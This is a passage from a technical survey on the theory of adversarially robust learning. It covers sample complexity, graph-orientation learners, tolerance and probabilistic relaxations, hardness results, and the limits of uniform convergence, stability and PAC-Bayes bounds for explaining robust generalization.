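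A learner given n − 1 of the labels has at most two vertices to choose between. If both are possible, it picks the one that the edge between them points to. It is therefore wrong on a left-out input only if that input's edge points away from the true labeling. Some orientation has at most d edges pointing away from each vertex, which gives an expected risk of at most d/n. For thresholds, the n + 1 labelings form a path. Directing all the path's edges the same way gives each vertex at most one outgoing edge, so the expected risk is at most 1/n.

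This method fails under attack because the learner receives a perturbation z instead of the input x. Each z gives a different graph, whose orientation may conflict with the others, and the attacker can search for a z that leads to a wrong prediction.

Montasser and colleagues therefore build a single graph whose vertices are all the data sets of n labeled examples on which some hypothesis makes no robust errors. An edge joins two data sets if they share n − 1 examples and the remaining two examples, one from each, have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. The edge is labeled z. A learner that has the n − 1 shared examples and receives z cannot tell which of the two inputs the attacker perturbed.

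To classify z, the learner lists every labeled example that could have produced z and that completes its sample to a vertex of the graph. If all completions have the same label, it predicts that label. Otherwise, an edge named z joins every positive completion to every negative one, and the learner predicts the label of a completion that all these edges point to. At most one label can have such a completion. If no such completion exists, the learner predicts +1.

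The adversarial out-degree of a data set is the number of its examples that have at least one edge pointing away from the data set. An example with several such edges counts only once, because the attacker needs only one successful perturbation. After training on n − 1 examples, the expected robust risk is at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by n.

When the attacker can make any substitution, the graph has no edges for n ≥ 2, because one shared example fixes the label of all the others and two neighbouring data sets could never disagree. For the class of pairs, suppose there are m pairs and a data set contains one member of each. Exchanging any member for its partner gives another valid data set, so these data sets form an m-dimensional cube with 2^m vertices and m·2^(m−1) edges. For any way of directing the edges, some vertex has at least m/2 edges pointing away from it, so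 the bound on the risk is no better than about 1/2. Larger data sets repeat some pairs, and a repeated example has no edges because its other copy already determines the label of the shared point.

### The best orientation and its dimension

Choosing the orientation with the smallest maximum out-degree gives a near-optimal learner for any H and U. In the realizable setting, its worst-case expected robust risk with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples.

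The proof uses an arbitrary competitor to define an orientation. It takes a data set of 2n examples, draws n of them at random with replacement, and trains the competitor on these. It directs an example's edges inward if the competitor has probability below 1/2 of making a robust error on that example, given that the draw left it out. This rule cannot direct an edge inward at both ends. The two data sets are identical without the examples in which they differ, so the competitor would have to predict both labels at the shared perturbation z with probability above 1/2, which is impossible. The number of examples with outgoing edges is then at most 8n times the competitor's risk, and dividing by 2n gives the factor of four.

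Montasser and colleagues also define a dimension g from the graph. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has, under every orientation, a data set with adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. For larger n, some orientation gives a learner with an expected robust risk of at most 1/3, which boosting can then reduce. A class is robustly learnable exactly when g is finite, and the realizable sample complexity lies between order g/α and order

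(g·log²(g/α) + log(1/δ)) / α.

For m pairs, g is between m and 3m, and the VC dimension is m. For the class of all functions against an attacker who can make any substitution, g is at most 1, although the VC dimension is infinite. It was not obvious that a dimension like g would exist, because in 2019 Ben-David and colleagues found a learning problem whose learnability no such dimension characterizes.

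The result does not give a practical algorithm, because the graph usually has infinitely many vertices and the learner has to optimize directions over all of them.

This learner also requires U(x) for every input, because at test time it must find the inputs that could have led to z. Adversarial training, the boosting learner of 2019 and both forms of bagging use only the perturbation sets of training examples. Montasser and colleagues call such learners local and show that they can fail where the graph-based learner needs no training data. In their example, the attacker can reach each contested point uᵢ from only one member of its pair. A learner with access to all of U gives uᵢ the label of that member. A local learner cannot determine which member it is for pairs missing from its sample, and for every sample size some choice of U gives it an expected robust risk of at least 1/6. The class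 has infinite VC dimension, so the example is consistent with the bagging theorems.

### One conjecture settled

The 2022 paper ends with three conjectures, which Montasser returned to in his 2023 thesis. One of them, that g is at most of order d for every attacker, has been proved. Montasser derives it from his analysis of bagging, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's counting argument gives an explicit constant. If each edge points toward the label that their vote predicts at z after training on the n − 1 shared examples, then the adversarial out-degree of a data set is the number of its examples on which the vote fails when that example is left out of training. That number is at most 60d, so g is at most 180d.

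Another conjecture is that a simpler dimension, one that does not involve orientations, determines the sample complexity of robust learning for each pair of H and U. This full-degree dimension is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has an edge at each of the n examples in every data set. Without an attacker, it equals the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the conjecture among the open problems.

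The remaining conjecture, which also appears to be open, is that the robust shattering dimension s does not characterize robust learnability, because g can be arbitrarily large while s stays bounded. The reason to expect this is that robust shattering requires a complete cube in the graph, with all 2^s combinations of alternatives, whereas full degree requires only that each data set can change at every position. For n = 2, a ring of eight data sets that change alternately in one example and in the other has full degree but contains no square. Classification with unboundedly many labels has a similar pair of dimensions, and Brukhim and colleagues showed in 2022 that the one corresponding to cubes, the Natarajan dimension, does not characterize learnability.

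### Competing at a larger radius

Other work changes the learner's goal. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced tolerance in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2023). The attacker can move inputs by up to ε, and the learner's robust risk at that radius should be at most α above the lowest robust risk in H at a larger radius, (1 + η)ε for some η > 0.

This helps because the learner can round each input to the nearest point of a grid before applying a hypothesis. If the grid is fine enough that every input is within ηε of a grid point, an attack of size ε followed by rounding moves the input by at most (1 + η)ε, so any hypothesis that is robust at the larger radius is still correct. Rounding also leaves each example with only finitely many effective perturbations. Their number k is exponential in the input dimension p, with log k of order p·log(1 + 1/η) for small η. One call to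 RERM with these perturbation sets is therefore enough, with a sample of order d·log k/α up to smaller logarithmic factors. The resulting predictor is usually outside H, but it differs from a member of H only in rounding its input first.

The best earlier bound for tolerant learning has the same form, of order

(d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/η)) + log(1/δ)) / α,

again up to logarithmic factors. At CIFAR-10 size, with p = 3,072 and η = 0.1, the term p·log(1 + 1/η) is more than 7,000. Bagging avoids this factor, but rounding needs only one call to RERM, so tolerance may still save computation.

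The weaker benchmark allows a tolerant learner to have a higher robust risk than the best hypothesis in the class. In the earlier example of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, the lowest robust risk at ε = 0.1 is 0.2. With η = 0.5, the learner is compared with the lowest robust risk at radius 0.15, which is 0.3. Its robust risk at ε = 0.1 may therefore be 0.3, while the best threshold achieves 0.2.

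### Ignoring rare perturbations

Probabilistic robustness relaxes the loss by counting an error on an example only if the hypothesis misclassifies more than a fraction q of the perturbation set, measured, for instance, by volume.

Like averaging over the perturbation set, the relaxed loss removes the difficulty for some classes. The class of VC dimension 1 on which proper learners fail with ten examples has about ten million private regions in each perturbation set. If these regions are equally large and q is one in ten million, every hypothesis has zero relaxed loss on the data, and a learner needs no examples. The number of regions grows exponentially with the sample size at which proper learners fail. So for every small q, there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which proper learning needs at least order log(1/q) examples under the worst-case loss and none under the relaxed loss.

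But proper learners fail again after a small change to the class. Suppose all hypotheses wrongly predict −1 on a common region that fills exactly a share q of each perturbation set. The VC dimension is still 1, since the hypotheses agree on this region. Even a tiny private region then pushes the misclassified share above q, so the relaxed losses have the same patterns as the worst-case losses did for the original class. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* also concludes that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee proper learning under a natural relaxation of the worst-case loss.

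The sudden jump at q causes this failure. The misclassified share is an average of ordinary losses at randomly perturbed inputs. Averaging does not increase Rademacher complexity, so the complexity of the shares is at most of order √(d/n). If the loss changes by at most L times the change in the share, its complexity is at most L times that of the shares, and ERM succeeds. No finite L works for a threshold, because the loss jumps at q. A loss that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share goes from 1% to 3% has L = 50, which multiplies the bound on the sample size by L² = 2,500.

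### Labels and unlabeled inputs

The main result of *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022), by Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, is that the count of whole perturbation sets, w, determines how many examples need labels in robust learning, though not how many examples are needed in total. In the realizable setting, the learner needs on the order of w/α labels, up to logarithmic factors and a confidence term, if it also has about as many unlabeled inputs as a fully supervised method would need labeled ones.

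In the class of pairs, all hypotheses agree on every aᵢ and bᵢ, so labels carry no information and w = 0. The learner still has to find out which member of each pair occurs, but it can learn this as well from unlabeled inputs as from labeled ones. With 1,000 equally likely pairs, about 3,900 unlabeled inputs alone reduce the expected robust risk to 1%.

For other classes, the method first treats each hypothesis as undefined wherever the attacker can get both labels from it. These partial functions have VC dimension w, and known methods can learn them from on the order of w/α labeled examples, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues note that such methods guarantee few errors on unaltered inputs but not on perturbed ones. The learner therefore uses this predictor only to label the unlabeled inputs, then runs an agnostic robust learner on them. If a share α of the guessed labels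 is wrong, the perfectly robust hypothesis has a robust risk of at most α on the relabeled data. The agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri then gives a robust risk of order α from on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/α unlabeled inputs.

Unlabeled data also replace most labels in the Gaussian model, but that saving depends on the shape of the distribution, while the saving here holds for all distributions. Ordinary learning has no comparable saving in the worst case, because the coin-flip argument works even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly.

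### When the true label changes with the input

In all these results, the correct answer after the attacker moves x to z is still y, the label of the original input x. Another definition uses the true label at z. Under that definition, h fails on x when h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x), where c is the true labeling function.

The two definitions agree if c is constant on the perturbation set of every example that occurs, as one usually assumes for imperceptible changes to photographs. Otherwise they can differ a lot. In the threshold example with ε = 0.1, the true threshold at 0.5 has a robust risk of 0.2 under the fixed-label definition and zero when the label depends on z. A learned threshold at 0.48 also has a fixed-label robust risk of 0.2, but its risk is 0.22 when the label depends on z, because the attacker can move every x between 0.38 and 0.6 into the interval between the two thresholds.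 Under that definition, any learned threshold other than 0.5 has a risk above 0.2, however close it is to 0.5.

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau and colleagues proved that under this definition, no nontrivial class of functions on p-bit strings is robustly learnable for all distributions, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. A class is trivial if it consists of only one function, or of two functions that disagree on every input.

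The proof needs only two hypotheses that agree on some strings and disagree on others. Changing one bit at a time leads from a string where they agree to one where they disagree, so at some step they agree at a string x and disagree at a string x′ that differs from x by one bit. Let the data consist of x alone. Both hypotheses then fit every sample, so the learner cannot tell which is true. Whatever it predicts at x′ is wrong for one of them, and the attacker can move x to x′. The average robust risk over the two cases is therefore at least 1/2, for every sample size.

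This is consistent with the learnability of VC classes under the fixed-label definition. At least one of the two hypotheses changes its label between x and x′, and the fixed-label definition counts that hypothesis itself as vulnerable at x.

### Monotone conjunctions

Robust learning is sometimes possible when the distribution is restricted. A monotone conjunction is positive exactly when all the bits in a certain set are 1. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that, under the uniform distribution, a sample of size polynomial in p is enough to learn this class robustly if the attacker can flip b bits, with b of order log p. If b grows faster than log p, no sample of polynomial size is enough.

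The standard learner starts with the conjunction of all p bits and removes each bit that is 0 in some positive example. It never removes a bit of the true conjunction, so it can err only at strings where the true conjunction is positive. If that conjunction is long, the attacker can rarely reach such a string. With b = 1 and at least 11 bits in the conjunction, the probability that the attacker can reach one is below 0.6%. If the conjunction has at most ten bits, positive examples are common enough for the learner to find it exactly. For p = 1,000, about 20,300 examples guarantee a robust risk below 1% with 95% confidence. With b = 10, the same calculation gives about 340 billion examples.

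More flips also make learning harder for every other learner. Suppose the target is one of two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bit in common, and the attacker can flip up to b = 10 bits. With a probability of about 98%, a sample of 10,000 random strings contains no positive example of either conjunction, so the learner cannot tell them apart. But for about 59% of strings, the attacker can satisfy one conjunction and not the other, and any prediction on the altered string is wrong for one of the two. The learner's robust risk, averaged over the two conjunctions, is therefore at least about 29%. The sample size needed to see a positive example grows like 2^(2b), which is polynomial in p only if b is at most of order log p.

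### Statistical and computational obstacles

A class may also be robustly learnable from few examples even though no fast algorithm can learn it robustly. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed such a task in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). A simple linear classifier is enough to learn it in the ordinary sense, and a small sample contains enough information to find a robust classifier. But efficient algorithms that access the data only through estimated averages (the statistical query model) cannot find a robust classifier, even for small perturbations.

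A short example of the same kind uses a pseudorandom function F_K from cryptography. The function maps a string r to a label using a secret key K, and no efficient algorithm that sees its labels on random strings can predict new ones noticeably better than by guessing. Let r be a random string of +1s and −1s, let the label be y = F_K(r), and let the input consist of r and one extra coordinate equal to 0.1·y. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

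Without an attacker, the sign of the extra coordinate gives the label. The attacker can set this coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute F_K(r) from r, and it can recover r by rounding. A 128-bit key gives 2^128 candidate classifiers. By the union bound, about 9,200 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any key consistent with all of them gives a robust risk of at most 1%. If the function is secure, finding such a key is infeasible, and every efficient learner has a robust risk close to 1/2 or higher.

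Bagging does not avoid this obstacle, because each call to RERM would have to find a consistent key. It does show that when the dual VC dimension d′ is moderate, the difficulty lies in RERM. Montasser notes that an efficient algorithm for RERM makes the class efficiently robustly learnable in the realizable setting. The agnostic setting also requires an efficient way to compute the robust loss of a given hypothesis.

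In a model from 2021, the learner has no description of U and can only submit a predictor and an example to a perfect attack, which returns a perturbation that fools the predictor if one exists. A learner that uses bagging needs a number of attacks that is at most the Littlestone dimension times a polynomial in d and d′. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when examples arrive one at a time. The earlier bound was exponential in d and d′. But the Littlestone dimension is infinite even for thresholds on the real line, so the new bound gives no guarantee for them.

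## Bounds tied to the training algorithm

A capacity bound covers every hypothesis in H, including many that a given training procedure would never return. Leaving those out should give a smaller bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, excluded as many as possible by keeping only the predictors that training returns on typical samples. They still found classifiers with almost no test error for which the bound is close to 1. Some researchers responded by changing which predictors the bound covers. Stability and PAC-Bayes arguments use the training procedure in other ways.

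### The smallest class that training can produce

Fix a distribution and a training algorithm, and let h_S be the predictor that the algorithm returns on the sample S. Choose a collection of typical samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the largest value of

|R(h_S) − R̂_S′(h_S)|

over all typical samples S and S′, for the choice of typical samples that makes this value smallest. Here R̂_S′(h_S) is the error rate on S′ of the predictor trained on S. Every predictor in the comparison comes from a typical sample, so removing any of them would leave that sample without a guarantee.

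The bound pairs each predictor with samples it was not trained on. One may discard a share δ of all samples, but must discard the same ones for every predictor. If each predictor fails on one particular sample, and these samples are as common as any others, discarding a small share leaves most of the failures in place.

### A sample with its noise negated

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and p noise coordinates, where p is much larger than the number of training examples n. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/p in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to raise y⟨w, x⟩ on every example. The resulting weights are 2nu on the signal coordinates and,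 on the noise coordinates, the sum of yᵢ times the noise part of example i.

A prediction is correct when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. The table lists the parts of this score for p = 1,000n, and the fourth column gives the typical size of the random part.

| Input | Signal | The example's own noise | Noise of other examples | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | none | ±1 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | +32 | ±1 | 36 |
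| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | ±1 | −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies about 0.004% of new examples. If we negate the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the classifier misclassifies every modified example.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the negated sample S′ has the same distribution as S. For any choice of the collection of typical samples with δ = 5%, S and S′ are both typical with probability at least 90%. The classifier h_S almost always has a tiny risk and an error rate of 1 on S′. There is therefore a pair S and S′, both typical, for which h_S has both properties, so the bound is at least 1 minus the risk, or more than 99.99%. The theorem gives the same conclusion for any δ below 1/4, provided p exceeds n by a large enough factor.

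A standard Rademacher bound fails here too. The weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training scores are about 36, so the complexity term is about 1.9 at every sample size. The theorem rules out a better two-sided bound based on some further property of the noise weights, because it is already limited to weights that training produces.

### Experiments with networks

Nagarajan and Kolter came to this example after measuring how existing bounds change with the training set size n. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but two bounds based on weight norms grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as many images would divide the test error by 2.7 and multiply the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds grew because the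 weights moved farther from their starting values when the training set was larger.

These networks updated their weights after every image. With 32 images per update, the bounds did shrink, but only in proportion to n^(−0.23), while test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.44).

In another experiment, a network was trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. It had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units and was trained on n examples, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. Its test error fell in proportion to 1/√n. To build the bad sample, Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points, although they have the same distribution as the original sample. The argument for the linear classifier therefore applies to this network too,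 except that the failure was measured rather than proved.

The result depends on the task. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points correctly, so the lower bound no longer followed.

The spheres also illustrate the two definitions of robust error. Each moved point lies 0.1 away from a training point, and the network gives both points the same label. If an attacker had moved the training point there, the prediction would count as correct under the fixed-label definition but as an error under the definition that uses the true label of the altered input.

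### The same argument with an attacker

Uniform convergence fails in the linear example for a different reason than in the class of VC dimension 1 that proper learners cannot robustly learn. In that class, the loss is robust, the distribution depends on the learner, and the hypothesis with the large gap is a bad choice. The linear example uses ordinary loss and a fixed distribution, and its classifier is nearly perfect. The bound is large only because this classifier has a high error rate on a sample it was not trained on. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore say their result neither implies nor contradicts theorems about learnability, which concern all distributions.

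The result extends to robust loss if the attack is weak. Suppose the attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The worst such move lowers every score by ε times the length of the weights, or 6ε√n. At ε = 0.25/√n, the scores drop by 1.5, and the robust risk is about 0.7% when p = 1,000n. The classifier still misclassifies the whole negated sample, since the attacker may also leave an input unchanged. The tightest two-sided bound on the robust gap is therefore at least 99.3%, while the classifier's actual robust gap is below one percentage point. The attack's radius is an eighth of 2/√n, the radius at which the two classes begin to overlap, so the attack is not negligible.

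Under a stronger attack, with ε = 1/√n, a bound near 1 is no longer misleading. The attack lowers scores by 6. Training examples still score about 30, but new examples now average −2, and the robust risk is about 98%. The robust gap is therefore about 98 points. A classifier that used only the signal coordinates would make no robust errors. The noise weights barely affect ordinary predictions, but the attacker can exploit them by perturbing the noise coordinates.

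### Bounds on a simpler predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, answer that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the trained predictor h with a surrogate g, a related predictor that depends less on the sample, and split the gap of h into three parts:

R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(h)]

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. Controlling the change in risk and the change in training error requires other methods.

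For the linear classifier, a natural surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. The surrogate makes no errors, and its class-wide bound is small because only the few signal weights remain. The original classifier's gap then comes from the first bracket, which is 0.004% by direct calculation. The identity also holds for robust loss. Against the attack at ε = 1/√n, the first bracket is 98 percentage points, so the whole robust gap comes from the noise weights.

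Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same simplified classifier, and they object that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. Negrea and colleagues in effect accept this, since they split the gap into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that it does not.

In their second example, the surrogate needs to discard only a little information. Inputs are strings of 2m random bits. The trained classifier errs on a string only if the training set contains that string with every bit flipped, but not the string itself. Its risk is at most n/2^(2m), yet flipping every bit and label in the sample gives an equally likely sample on which the same classifier almost always gets everything wrong. The surrogate is a random classifier that replaces the first k bits of each training input with new random bits. For strings of 100 bits and n = 1,000, the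 resulting bound on the gap is about 1.4% for k = 20 and 0.001% for k = 30. In general, the split doesn't help if the surrogate discards nothing, because its gap is then the same as the original classifier's, or if it discards everything, because its average training error then equals the risk one wanted to bound.

### Predictors that fit the sample exactly

Linear regression with noisy labels gives a sharper test, because theory predicts the exact size of the gap. Let y be a linear function of x plus noise of variance σ², and measure squared error. When x has more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many linear predictors fit the sample exactly, including its noise. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the risk of the one with the smallest weights approaches σ², the lowest possible. Its training error is zero, so its gap also approaches σ², as must any bound that explains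 its success.

Negrea and colleagues proved that no two-sided bound covering the typical outputs can be as low as 1.5σ². They recovered the correct value by using a surrogate, the smallest-weight predictor fitted to noiseless labels. Its training error on the noisy labels is about σ², its generalization gap shrinks uniformly, and the extra risk from fitting the noise vanishes. They first claimed a slightly more general result, but the corrected version requires the same conditions as an earlier direct analysis by Bartlett and colleagues.

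Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, looked for a bound on the trained predictor itself. In their model, a few signal coordinates have variance 1, and a huge number of junk coordinates have a total variance of λ, which grows more slowly than the number of training examples, n. The junk parts of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so the predictor can use them to absorb each training example's noise. The junk coordinates have almost no effect on its predictions for new examples.

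A bound for all predictors with weights up to the required size fails completely, because the largest gap among them grows without limit as n/λ increases. For example, with n = 10,000 and λ = 100, the smallest-weight predictor has a squared norm of about 100σ². Another predictor of the same norm puts half its squared norm on a signal coordinate whose true weight is zero, and the other half on junk coordinates that cancel a tenth of each resulting prediction on the sample. Its risk is about 51σ² and its training error about 41.5σ², a gap of 9.5σ².

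The two-sided bound still fails when the class is restricted to typical outputs. Suppose a predictor is fitted to the sample after the junk coordinates are negated. If there are only junk coordinates, it predicts −y wherever the original label is y, so its squared error on the original sample averages 4σ². Its risk is close to σ², so a two-sided bound must allow a gap of about 3σ². Zhou and colleagues prove that this lower bound also holds with signal coordinates, and for many other methods that fit the sample exactly.

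Both obstacles disappear if the bound covers only predictors with zero training error. Neither the predictor with a gap of 9.5σ² nor the one fitted to negated junk fits the sample exactly. For the remaining predictors of limited norm, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound tight enough to give σ² for the smallest-weight solution. The bound also covers solutions with somewhat larger weights. In this model, small weights and an exact fit together ensure a small risk, but neither is enough alone.

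*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou et al., 2021) extended this approach to arbitrary classes of linear predictors on Gaussian data. Its bound uses the Gaussian width of the class, which is the expected largest value of ⟨w, x⟩ over weights w in the class for a random Gaussian input x. For weights of norm at most M, the width is about M times the typical length of x. In the example with n = 10,000, the squared width divided by n is 1.01σ², almost exactly the risk the bound is meant to explain. The method recovers the earlier result for the predictor with the smallest Euclidean norm and gives a new one for the predictor with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

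These theorems concern ordinary squared error, and the same predictor behaves much worse under attack. If r is its error on an unaltered input, an attacker with Euclidean radius ε can raise the squared error to (|r| + ε‖w‖)². On the training sample r is zero. On new data r is roughly Gaussian with variance σ², which gives

robust gap ≈ σ² + 1.6·εσ‖w‖.

At n/λ = 100, the norm is about 10σ, so an attack with ε = 0.1 raises the gap from σ² to 2.6σ². At n/λ = 10,000, the same attack raises it to about 17σ². The ordinary gap stays near σ² throughout. Fitting the noise adds almost nothing to ordinary risk, but it requires large weights, which make the predictor increasingly vulnerable to attack.

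*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the robust gap for nonlinear predictors. If a predictor fits noisy labels exactly and its output changes by at most L per unit of distance, its robust gap is at least σ² − L²ε², because its robust training error is at most L²ε² and no predictor has a risk below σ². When Lε is smaller than σ, more data cannot close this gap unless training stops fitting the noise.

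### Stability of gradient descent

Stability arguments, like the one for the problem with missing coordinates, bound the gap without uniform convergence, using a limit on how much the trained predictor depends on any one example. If replacing one training example changes the loss on every input by at most s, the expected gap is at most s, because the only difference between a training example and a fresh one is that the training example influenced the predictor.

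Gradient descent on ordinary losses can satisfy this condition. Consider two runs with the same starting weights and step size η, on samples of n examples that differ in one example. If the loss is convex in the weights, with gradients of length at most G that change by at most β per unit change in the weights, then for η up to 2/β, a step on the shared examples never moves the two weight vectors farther apart. The replaced example has weight 1/n in the average gradient, so it adds at most 2ηG/n to their distance at each step. After T steps, the weights differ by at most 2ηGT/n and the losses by at most 2ηG²T/n, so the guarantee weakens with longer training but improves with more data.

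Xing, Song and Cheng in 2021, and Jiancong Xiao and colleagues in 2022, applied stability to adversarial training. This is difficult because the worst-case loss is not smooth, even when the ordinary loss is. Its gradient depends on the worst perturbation, which a tiny change in the weights can move from one side of the ball to the other. For example, with one weight and the linear loss −ywx, the ordinary gradient is −yx for every w, but the worst-case loss is −ywx + ε|w|, whose gradient jumps by 2ε as w passes through zero.

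Suppose the gradient changes by at most κ per unit change in the input. Two perturbations of the same input are at most 2ε apart, so a step on a shared example can separate the two weight vectors by up to 2ηκε. Adding this to the effect of the replaced example gives

expected robust gap ≤ 2ηTG·(G/n + κε).

The κε term grows with training time and the attack radius but does not shrink as n grows. For G = κ = 1, ε = 0.03 and n = 50,000, it is 1,500 times as large as the G/n term.

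Part of this growth is real. Suppose all examples are the zero vector with label −1, the loss is ⟨w, z⟩, and the attacker may add ε to any one coordinate. Training starts at zero weights, where no perturbation raises the loss, so the weights stay at zero. Now replace one example with a vector whose coordinates are all slightly negative. The first step makes every weight slightly positive. The attacker then adds ε to the coordinate with the largest weight, and the next step lowers that weight by about ηε. The same then happens to the next largest weight, and so on. After T such steps, the weights are about ηε√T away from zero, however large n is, provided there are at least T coordinates.

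The robust gap can be small even when the weights are unstable. For linear classifiers with bounded weights in a fixed dimension, the Rademacher bound shows that the gap goes to zero as n grows, so the term in the stability bound that does not shrink comes from a limit of the stability argument. Network losses are not convex, so each step can multiply the distance between the weights by up to 1 + ηβ, and the guarantee can deteriorate exponentially with training time.

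### Stability and robust overfitting

The stability bound matches robust overfitting in some respects. Its additional term is zero without an attacker, which is consistent with overfitting late in training being rare in ordinary deep learning. Stopping early also keeps the term small.

The bound matches the timing of overfitting less well. When the step size varies, the bound depends on the sum of the step sizes. In the standard CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, which cuts the learning rate tenfold twice, the first 100 epochs contribute 100 units to this sum, the next 50 contribute 5 and the last 50 contribute 0.5. The bound therefore grows by only 5.5% in the second half of training, when most of the overfitting occurs.

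Growth in the gradients could explain the difference, since G and κ may increase as the network fits the attacked images more closely. But the bound treats them as constants, so it does not predict when they would increase. It also does not explain why adding images often narrows the robust gap, because its dominant term does not depend on sample size. More and colleagues list several recent papers that explain robust generalization through stability or training dynamics.

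### PAC-Bayes bounds for random predictors

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. One first fixes a prior distribution P without looking at the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(R̂_Q ‖ R_Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1),

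where R̂_Q and R_Q are the average training error and risk of predictors drawn from Q, and kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it covers robust loss without modification, and it does not require counting the patterns of robust losses. With n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 5,000, the robust risk is at most 9.5% if the robust training error is zero, and at most about 62% if the training error is 40%. Such a bound is useful if the divergence is well below n.

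The PAC-Bayes bound is weak for the class of VC dimension 1. In the group with 3n points, each hypothesis is vulnerable at n of them. If the prior P gives every hypothesis in the group equal probability, and Q selects one with no robust errors on the sample, the divergence is about 1.91n and the bound allows a robust risk of 85%. This agrees with the proof that proper learners fail on the class, and it shows that PAC-Bayes does not avoid the obstacle. The difficulty appears in the distance between Q and P instead of in the capacity of the robust loss class.

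Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds below 1 on the ordinary error of stochastic neural networks in 2017. In 2021, Viallard and colleagues developed PAC-Bayes bounds for the robustness of majority votes. A majority vote over classifiers drawn from a distribution Q, as in bagging, has at most twice the average robust risk of those classifiers.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for a trained network

Practitioners usually deploy one fixed network, so a bound for random weights has to be converted into one for fixed weights. The standard method adds random noise to the trained weights, small enough that, with probability at least 1/2, no output changes by more than a quarter of the margin γ on any input of bounded length. If a network tolerates more noise, the distribution of its noisy weights can be closer to the prior, which makes the bound smaller.

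Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, trace how this method came to cover attacks. Farnia and colleagues first gave bounds for specific attacks, including a single gradient step. Their bound contains the factor 1 + C, where

C = (ε/κ) · s_1⋯s_l · (s_1 + s_1s_2 + … + s_1⋯s_l).

Here sⱼ is the spectral norm of layer j, and κ is now a lower limit on the length of the loss gradient. For ten layers and ε/κ = 0.5, C is 5 if every norm is 1 and about a million if every norm is 2.

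Xiao and colleagues removed this factor in 2023. For inputs of length at most B and attacks of Euclidean radius ε, their bound on robust risk adds to the robust margin error on the sample a term of order

√( (B + ε)² · l²h ln(lh) · Φ / (γ²n) ),

apart from a confidence term, with h units in each of l layers. The factor Φ is the squared product of the spectral norms times Σ ‖Wⱼ‖_F²/sⱼ². The ordinary bound has B in place of B + ε. This small difference is possible because the noise condition already covers every input of bounded length, and an attack only makes the inputs slightly longer. With B = 28 and ε = 0.5, the term grows by less than 2% if the weights and margins stay the same. As with the best Rademacher bounds, the attack radius alone therefore cannot explain why robust gaps are so much larger than ordinary ones.

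The bound is also too large to be informative for networks of realistic size. A ReLU network's margin is at most √2 times the input length times the product of its spectral norms, and each ratio ‖Wⱼ‖_F²/sⱼ² is at least 1. So for any margin the network can reach, the added term is at least of order

√( l³h ln(lh) / (2n) ).

For ten layers of 512 units and 50,000 images, this is about 6.6 with the unspecified constant set to 1, and no choice of weights can reduce it. For three layers of 100 units it is about 0.4, but trained weights would have to be close to the ideal case to reach that value.

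Nagarajan and Kolter's objection applies even to better proofs of the same kind. The inequality behind PAC-Bayes bounds limits the difference between training error and risk in both directions, although the bounds appear to be one-sided. Some methods turn a PAC-Bayes bound into a bound for a fixed network by adding the change in loss that the noise causes. For these methods, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the final bound is at least about 22% of the tightest two-sided bound, minus a small correction. In their linear example, such a bound therefore cannot fall much below 0.22, although the classifier's risk is 0.004%.

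Jin and colleagues use the theory to guide training. Earlier bounds treat the random weights as independent, while theirs includes the correlations between them, which suggests that reducing these correlations would tighten the guarantee. They add a penalty on the correlations, estimated from each layer's activations, to adversarial training and report better robustness and generalization across several architectures and datasets. The improvement supports the penalty as a training method, but it does not show that the bound measures the gap, since a penalty can help even when the bound that inspired it is far above 1.

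## Whether network size and complexity measures predict the gap

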